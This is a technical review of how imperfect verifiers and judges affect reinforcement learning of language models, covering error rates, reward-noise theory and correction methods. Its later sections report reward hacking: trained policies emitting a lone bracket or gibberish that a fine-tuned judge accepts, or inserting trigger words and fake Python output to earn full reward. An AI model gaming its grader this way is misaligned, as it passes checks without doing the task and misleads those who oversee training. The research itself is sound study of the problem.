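Even a proof checker can give a wrong reward. Lean, a widely used one, checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

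### Judges

Language models used as judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 problems from MATH, a model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. An exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been unusually easy to spot.

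Asking several judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading models was worth about two independent votes. Some judges also accept outputs that contain no answer at all, which a policy can learn to exploit. (The section "Errors a model can learn to trigger" covers this, and "Rewarding work that is hard to judge" covers judges that grade against a list of criteria.)

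### Repairing false negatives

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied false negatives in training. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 maths problems, and collected 226,000 correctly formatted answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. In a manual check of 200 of those, only one was wrong. The most common cause of the false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

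The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all answers. There were over a million answers, so if nearly all the ones the verifier accepted were correct, its false-negative rate was about 10%. The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose a verifier always rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. About 2% of its rejections are mistakes if 20% of the model's answers are correct, but 47% are mistakes if 90% of the answers are correct.

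Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts for each. The rule-based verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts. Early in training, it found no correct answer for half of the prompts, while the language models that rechecked the rollouts found none for 35%. So for about 15% of prompts, the model had solved the problem at least once, but all eight rewards were 0 and GRPO had nothing to learn from. False negatives do the most harm on hard problems like these, where rejecting a single rollout can remove the only success in the group.

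Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks an answer only when the rules refuse it. It added 6% to the training time. They compared it with the rules alone on problems that they had picked because the rules made mistakes on them:

| Model | Benchmark | Rules alone | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| | Average of three others | 49.5% | 49.7% |
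| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| | Average of three others | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. The comparison on the other three benchmarks may be slightly unfair to TinyV, because the same rule-based verifier graded them, and a model trained with that verifier was rewarded for writing answers in the forms it accepts.

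Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, got weaker results from TinyV. They trained four models on DeepScaleR, and having TinyV recheck a sample of the rejected answers lowered the average scores of three models by 1.5 to 1.8 points and raised the fourth's by 0.4. All four did worse with a judge alone than with rules, and one ended up below where it had started. TinyV may have helped less here because it rechecked only a sample, and because DeepScaleR has many plain numerical answers that rules handle well. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

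### A more accurate verifier can be a worse one

Huang and colleagues also trained models with the verifiers they had measured. They used GRPO on DeepScaleR to train Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training. One run used the Hugging Face rules alone. Two others sent every answer the rules rejected to a 1.5-billion-parameter model to be checked again. One of these runs used the model as its developers had released it, and the other used a version fine-tuned to check answers.

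| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.995 | 0.935 | 55.0 |
| Rules and original model | 0.986 | 0.968 | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 0.983 | 0.973 | 55.6 |

The second opinion from the original model improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. With the fine-tuned version, rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply, even though precision and recall had suggested this version would do about as well. The policy had learned to produce a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model would often accept.

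The precision and recall figures couldn't have predicted this, because they came from another model's ordinary attempts to solve the problems, and hardly any of those would have consisted of a lone bracket. Huang and colleagues therefore tested such tricks on 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted empty symbols as the answer 29.5% of the time and the original model 23.6%, yet the policy trained with the original model never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the trick, so a stronger one might have exploited the original model too.

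A third verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted empty symbols 0.2% of the time, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

### Error rates change with the policy

Even without any tricks, a grader's error rate depends on which model wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated. A judge working without a reference answer can make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing.

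Both results compare different models, but error rates can also change within a single training run. Gupta and Joshi report that a fixed model that scores individual reasoning steps becomes less accurate as training proceeds. They only hypothesize a similar decline for verifiers that check answers against a key, and there is some evidence that these verifiers' error rates can instead fall. In Xu and colleagues' runs, false negatives made fewer prompts unusable later in training than at the start. The policy may have learned which forms of answer the verifier accepts, but it was also solving more of the problems, so a single false negative was less likely to leave a group with no rewards.

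Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem. The judge that missed strong models' mistakes rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. GRPO provides no training signal on a problem that every rollout solves, so the error rate on hard problems matters much more than the rate on easy ones. Errors also cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based verifier's failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt. If the answer key is in an unusual form, the verifier may reject every right answer to that problem, and sampling more rollouts won't help.

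### Measuring the errors that matter

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. To do this, people or a much better grader can check a sample of accepted rollouts and a sample of rejected ones.

Suppose a verifier accepted 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and a check of 200 accepted and 200 refused rollouts finds that 4 were wrongly accepted and 30 wrongly refused. Scaled up to all 1,000, there would be 8 false positives and 90 false negatives. The policy therefore gave 482 right answers and 518 wrong ones, so the false-negative rate is 19% and the false-positive rate is 1.5%. The sample needs to be fairly large, because finding no false positives among 300 wrong answers is still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. Reporting the rates separately for easy and hard problems also helps.

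Cai and colleagues track the false-negative rate throughout training with little extra computation. At each step, they send TinyV a random sample of the answers that the rules rejected. They scale up the number it accepts to estimate how many correct answers the rules rejected, then divide that estimate by the sum of itself and the number of answers the rules accepted. They use a moving average of this rate to keep up with the policy as it changes. This method assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV's verdicts are right. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

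False positives are harder to track because a wrongly accepted answer raises the measured reward just as a correct one does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, in general, developers can't detect them from what they observe in ordinary training. To detect them, someone has to independently check a sample of the accepted answers.

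## Random errors in the reward

Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. The errors are random in the sense that the chance of one depends only on whether the answer is right. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but they still weaken the reward.

### How much of the signal survives

A perfect verifier gives every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. The verifier above gives right answers 0.7 on average and wrong answers 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.5. If *r*\* is the intended reward, *r̃* is the measured reward, and FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates, then

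$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FP}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}.$$

The average reward is FP for a wrong answer (*r*\* = 0) and 1 − FN for a right one (*r*\* = 1). *J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the difference between the two.

Random errors add the same constant, FP, to every rollout's expected reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant and leaves, on average, *J* times the advantage that the intended rewards would have given. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that random errors therefore multiply Dr. GRPO's expected update by *J* without changing its direction.

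This holds even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers a hard problem 1,000 times and is right 5% of the time. If the verifier accepts 35 of the 50 right answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, 84% of the rewards go to wrong answers. But on average, a right answer still gets 0.475 more reward than the overall mean, and a wrong one gets 0.025 less. Training pushes up the wrong answers that the verifier accepted, but it pushes down the other wrong answers by slightly more in total. This works because the verifier accepts different wrong answers by chance each time.

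GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the loss. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured rewards. These are the gaps for the verifier above:

| Share of right answers | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
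| 95% | 4.6 | 1.1 |

When half the answers are right, the gap in GRPO falls by half, as it does in Dr. GRPO. On very hard or very easy problems, it falls to about a quarter of its original size. GRPO normally gives these problems extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the answers get the same reward. Random errors make the rewards more varied, which removes most of the extra weight.

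Random errors shrink the difference in average reward without reducing the scatter in the rewards, so the difference takes more answers to detect. In the earlier example, an experimenter needed 200 answers of each kind to detect a difference of 0.1. With a *J* of 0.5, that difference shrinks to 0.05, and the experimenter needs 800 of each kind.

### Above, at and below zero

*Rate or Fate?* follows this signal through a whole training run. For a single prompt under GRPO, with each answer simply right or wrong, the share *b* of wrong answers changes at the rate

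$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction. When *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the average update is zero, and the policy only drifts because of randomness in sampling. When it is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, and wrong answers take over. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones has a *J* of −0.1.

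*Rate or Fate?* concludes that errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as *J* is positive. It estimates that training needs about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. This assumes there is no KL penalty and the policy gets the problem right at least occasionally.

The delay also depends on the kind of error and the stage of training. False negatives, where the verifier rejects a right answer, slow training most near the end. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as long. The same cut takes ten times as long if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, because the share then falls only in inverse proportion to time. GRPO normally magnifies the last few failures because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which is small when failures are rare,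 but false negatives keep that spread from getting small.

False positives do the most harm near the start of training. Suppose 10% of answers are right and *J* is 0.3. In large groups, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.76 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. In groups of eight, the gaps are much closer, at 0.76 and 0.60, because a verifier that rejects 70% of right answers leaves 78% of groups with no reward.

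To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with GRPO, going through the data twice and flipping test results at various rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. At a *J* of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. False positives therefore lowered accuracy more at the same *J*, which fits the arithmetic for a model that fails most of the time. Neither run caught up with the clean one in two passes through the data.

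### Flipping rewards on purpose

Several other teams have deliberately corrupted accurate rewards, with very different results. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and no KL penalty. They reversed the rewards of all four rollouts for each randomly chosen question, so that right answers got 0 and wrong answers got 1.

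When rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, *J* was only 0.2, but the model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.85%. Lower flip rates reduced accuracy even less, and every run levelled off within 150 steps. At a flip rate of 50%, where *J* is zero, the model failed to learn.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected errors on individual answers to do little more than slow training down. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found the opposite. They used GRPO on MBPP, which has three tests per problem, and rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. In each of these runs, 10% of the test results were wrong:

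| What flips together | Best reward, Qwen3 8B | Best reward, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group of rollouts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors that affected individual rollouts or results lowered it by 3 to 4.6 points. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same in both models.

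Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, which is again *J*. If every rollout in a group succeeds, reversing the rewards marks them all as failures, and the group still produces no update. Flipping individual rewards, however, can produce an update from a group that should produce none. If eight programs are all correct and the verifier rejects one, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. With a 10% flip rate, 57% of groups of eight that should produce no update get mixed rewards and produce one. As the model improves, more of its groups are all correct, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes even a single error produce a full-sized update. Individual errors might have had a milder effect for Lv and colleagues, who used PPO,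 which doesn't divide within groups.

In a larger set of runs on Qwen3 8B, Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole groups and varied the share of groups affected. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890 at flip rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because they come from 90 validation problems and a handful of runs, and the true loss at 20% could be as much as 2.9 points. At 40%, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but it solved as many as before when allowed 16 attempts. The noise apparently made the model less consistent without removing its ability to find solutions.

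In a small check on graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B went from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. There was one run per setting and only 198 questions, so the check could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and flipped the reward of each answer independently:

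| False positives, false negatives | *J* | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5%, 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily as *J* falls, and the largest loss is 30.7 points. On harder competition problems at a *J* of 0.3, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. Llama-3.2-3B, however, lost only 0.2 points on those problems and scored higher than at a *J* of 0.7.

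### Why the losses differ so much

One reason is the KL penalty. Without it, training eventually reaches the same limit for any positive *J*. The penalty makes the limit depend on the size of the reward difference relative to β, and random errors multiply that difference by *J*. Suppose a model starts with 10% right answers and trains on undivided rewards with a β of 0.1. By the formula from earlier, its limit is almost 100% with a perfect verifier, 94% at a *J* of 0.5, 69% at 0.3 and 23% at 0.1, and more training would not raise it. With a β of 0.01, the limit would be almost 100% in all four cases.

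El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO training with a KL penalty settles at a lower accuracy with random errors than without them, though still above the starting model's accuracy if *J* is positive. Lv and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the simple version of the theory in *Rate or Fate?* doesn't include one, so their results don't contradict this one.

The length of training also matters, because slower learning looks the same as permanent damage if a run stops before the policy trained with noisy rewards has caught up. Lv and colleagues' runs had levelled off, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the El Mansouri runs also left out PPO's clipping of the probability ratio, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues stress that clipping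 steadies the updates but doesn't restore the lost signal.

Base models also differ in how well they tolerate noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' setup with 30% of questions flipped, though a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning ability, since the model did poorly even with clean rewards. Noise may not be the only cause, because the same model was also unstable in Plesner and colleagues' runs with clean rewards, where it peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

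It is also unclear how much the model needed to learn from the reward. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers. They collected 40 phrases common in the outputs of a successfully trained model, such as "First I need to", and gave a reward of 0.025 for each one that appeared, up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500, but later got worse because it kept going back over finished solutions until it hit the length limit.

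Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before reinforcement learning, which only brought the ability out. If so, their flipping experiment is a weak test of how much accuracy matters, because the model could gain about 65 of the roughly 71 points that clean rewards added without any information about which answers were right.

### Gains from random rewards

In the most extreme case, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the true answers. The theory predicts no learning from random rewards because their *J* is zero.

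The effect was mostly limited to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data was collected.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move relative to its previous value. With a bound of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely, so clipping never stops its probability from rising, but it stops a fall at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping stops a rise at 0.012 and a fall at 0.008. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so clipping can leave the policy doing more of what it already favoured. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues argue that strengthening this habit improved its answers.

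Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so in 3.8%. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If the model had seen the test, training with random rewards might only have made it easier to recall answers. A third group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. The group attributes these gains to the strength of the model.

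Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. But if a model gains 21 points from rewards that contain no information, a gain of 20 points from a noisy verifier is not evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Experiments on noise need a comparison run with random rewards and a benchmark newer than the model.

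### When the errors are not random

Plesner and colleagues state in their title that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Zhu and Kang (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that noisy data is destructive. But they introduced errors by replacing correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers the model itself had given, rather than by flipping rewards at random.

According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong, with steady losses in between. When the model had more than one attempt at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

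A wrong answer key does much more harm when it matches a mistake the model already makes. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and makes various other mistakes the remaining 40%. If the key contains that common wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. *J* is then −0.5 for this problem, and the same mistake is rewarded each time the problem comes up. If the key instead contained an answer the model never gives, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem under GRPO.

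The average *J* over a dataset can be high even when *J* is negative on some of the problems. If *J* is −0.5 on 10% of the problems and the verifier is perfect on the rest, the average is 0.85, but training still pushes the model towards wrong answers on that 10%.

Real graders also make errors that depend on the answer. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each one. A 30-billion-parameter judge took Qwen3 8B to 0.871, not far below the 0.900 of the real tests, but a 4-billion-parameter judge took it only to 0.704. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, which is well within chance on 200 prompts. It clearly beat the one trained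 with a 65% accurate model. So moderately accurate graders can be good enough, but neither experiment separates how often the grader was wrong from what kind of mistakes it made. (The section "Errors a model can learn to trigger" takes up mistakes that a policy can exploit.)

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can try to correct for the errors mathematically. Jingkang Wang and colleagues (2018) did this for Q-learning on control tasks. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely each measured reward is for each true one. Inverting the matrix gives substitute rewards that equal the true rewards on average. The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers trained with unreliable labels.

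Cai and colleagues adapt this to pass/fail rewards and call it the backward correction. The substitute reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\mathrm{FP}}{J}.$$

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The correction also makes rewards vary more, and this variation grows as *J* (1 minus the two error rates) shrinks. With rates of 40% and 50%, a pass becomes 6 and a fail becomes −4.

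Applying this correction before GRPO's normalisation has no effect, because the normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected value directly as the multiplier in the update.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN). Accepted answers get a weight of FN and rejected answers get FN − 1, so in the example the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right answers and 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5 for wrong ones. Making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely, because probabilities sum to one. The weights stay between −1 and 1 however small *J* is, which makes this version more stable under heavy noise. The false-negative rate comes from the TinyV rechecks described earlier, which cover about a tenth of the rejected answers.

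Neither correction changes the direction of the expected update, which was already right. The forward weight is the measured reward minus the constant 1 − FN, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect the average update, so even a badly wrong estimate of FN would leave it unchanged. The forward correction does change the noise in each step and the weight of each prompt. It doesn't divide by the group's spread, and it lowers the probability of the answers in a group that failed entirely, whereas GRPO makes no update from such a group.

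The same is true of El Mansouri and colleagues' correction for Dr. GRPO. They use the backward formula with one pair of error rates for all prompts and then subtract the group's mean, so the result is the ordinary advantage divided by *J*. A developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and lowering β. This would counteract a KL penalty that has become too strong for the weakened signal, and the correction did help:

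| False positives, false negatives | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

With light noise, the corrected Llama model beat the 65.7% it had reached with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, which helps the model generalise. A simpler possibility is that the clean run would also have benefited from larger updates.

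For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation of the measured rewards with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. This changes the balance between prompts. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model as the grader, and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. They also ran the version of the correction that GRPO cancels, which should match the uncorrected run except for chance. With one of the reward models, it scored 3.6 points lower than the uncorrected run. They interpret this as evidence that the partial correction does harm, but the gap looks more like variation between runs. If so, gains of less than 3 points are hard to distinguish from chance.

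Estimating the error rates takes labelled data. The reward models graded equal numbers of right answers and deliberately corrupted ones, drawn from a held-out 20% of the training problems. One reward model had 21.6% false positives and 32.4% false negatives, which gives a *J* of 0.46. The other, AceMath-7B-RM, had a *J* of 0.59, based on the error rates given earlier. The grader with the lower *J* produced the better policy in both comparisons that used Dr. GRPO without the correction. For Llama-3.2-1B, the policy scored 64.0% with that grader and 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM. Either the error rates were different on the policy's own answers or the errors weren't random, and in both cases *J* from a calibration set is a poor guide to which grader will train the better policy. The correction still raised these two scores to 68.5% and 59.2%. On a coding task where the reward model accepted 53%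 of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

Gupta and Joshi report similarly mixed gains for Cai and colleagues' approach. With a simulated verifier that rejects right answers in certain formats, the forward correction scored 31.2 and uncorrected training scored 20.4. With real verifiers, the correction beat the rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Leaving noise uncorrected also hurt skills outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, dropped from 73.9 to 43.9.

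Nobody has tested either team's method against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. On Zhu and Kang's labels, the forward correction failed even when they supplied the true error rates. It applies the same pair of rates to every problem, including those with a negative *J*, so it keeps rewarding the model's own mistakes. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

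## Errors a model can learn to trigger

A verifier might judge every answer correctly except that it accepts anything containing the word "Certainly". Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time and uses the word in 1% of its answers. The verifier then accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a random error that small would hardly matter. But an answer with the word always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common and the error rate rises with it. Once every answer contains the word, the verifier accepts every wrong answer and *J* has fallen from 0.99 to 0. Measuring *J* before training would therefore have been badly misleading.

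This error is systematic because it depends on a property of the output. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

The problem is older than language models. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with a "corrupted reward channel" in 2017, and according to Gupta and Joshi they showed that a few wrongly rewarded states can cause a loss close to the worst possible. For example, suppose an agent moves among 1,000 rooms. Rewards are accurate in 999 of them, but one worthless room always gives the maximum reward. If the agent wandered at random, it would get a wrong reward 0.1% of the time. But an agent that maximises its reward goes to the worthless room and stays there, so nearly all its rewards are wrong.

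### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues added errors like these to an accurate verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the accurate verifier. Training used the GRPO variant DAPO and lasted 500 steps, each with 64 new sums and four rollouts per sum.

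Each run had one kind of error. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, on 500 new sums after training:

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
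| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort the outcomes into three kinds. One is a delay, in which the true reward rises more slowly than with an accurate verifier but reaches about the same level. The random errors and the formatting error had roughly this effect, although when the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still more than 13 points behind after 500 steps.

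In a plateau, the true reward rises for a while and then stalls below the level it would have reached with accurate rewards. This happened when the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to get close. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so most groups produced no update, and training no longer pushed the policy to get the last digits right.

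"Certainly" also led to a plateau, while "python" led to a collapse, in which the true reward falls during training. Satisfying either rule earns full reward, so the difference must come from how the models satisfied them. With "Certainly", they put the word in front of arithmetic that was mostly correct. With "python", they replaced the arithmetic with something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one model reported an output of −33.054. Because the code always earned full reward, training never brought the arithmetic back.

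The same pattern appeared across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these runs used the same artificial task.

Another experiment shows that the starting error rate predicts the damage poorly. It narrowed the rule that accepts close answers to accept errors on only one side of the right answer. The new rule accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the right answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted range, which pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

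### Which triggers do the most harm

To explain why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues ask whether answers that contain a trigger tend to be better or worse than other answers. Their measure, the conditional advantage, takes only the outputs that contain the trigger *t* and averages the advantages that an accurate verifier would have given them:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ contains }t\big].$$

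Here *A*\* is the advantage based on accurate rewards. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

They then tested about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted anything containing it. They describe four of the runs in detail (the products in the fourth column are simple arithmetic):

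| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the first run, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out, and the model learned almost as well as with an accurate verifier. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were frequent or not, but correct reasoning spread with them, so they caused a plateau.

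Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the damage follows the conditional advantage times the starting frequency. This product is the average true advantage over all outputs, with outputs that lack the trigger counted as zero, so it measures how strongly accurate rewards would push the trigger's frequency up or down. In the table, the larger of two products with the same sign goes with the lower final reward. But there was far more harm at −0.017 than at +0.033, so the sign matters separately from the size. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat frequency and conditional advantage as two factors and don't multiply them.

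"Let me verify" died out even though the verifier always rewarded it. A possible explanation comes from Geodesic's toy policy, where the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours grows faster. At the start, about 20% of answers were right and only 6% contained the phrase, so right answers could spread first. Once nearly every answer is right, the phrase adds nothing to the reward. This doesn't establish how common a trigger has to be, because learning to use a phrase may be much easier than learning arithmetic.

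The same reasoning helps with another result. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a verifier that accepted the trigger only some of the time. If the code never gives the right answer, then writing it earns the acceptance rate on average:

| How often "python" pays off | Average reward for code | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.0 | Collapse |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | Long delay, with Qwen recovering after about step 100 |
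| 50% of the time | 0.5 | Close to normal training |

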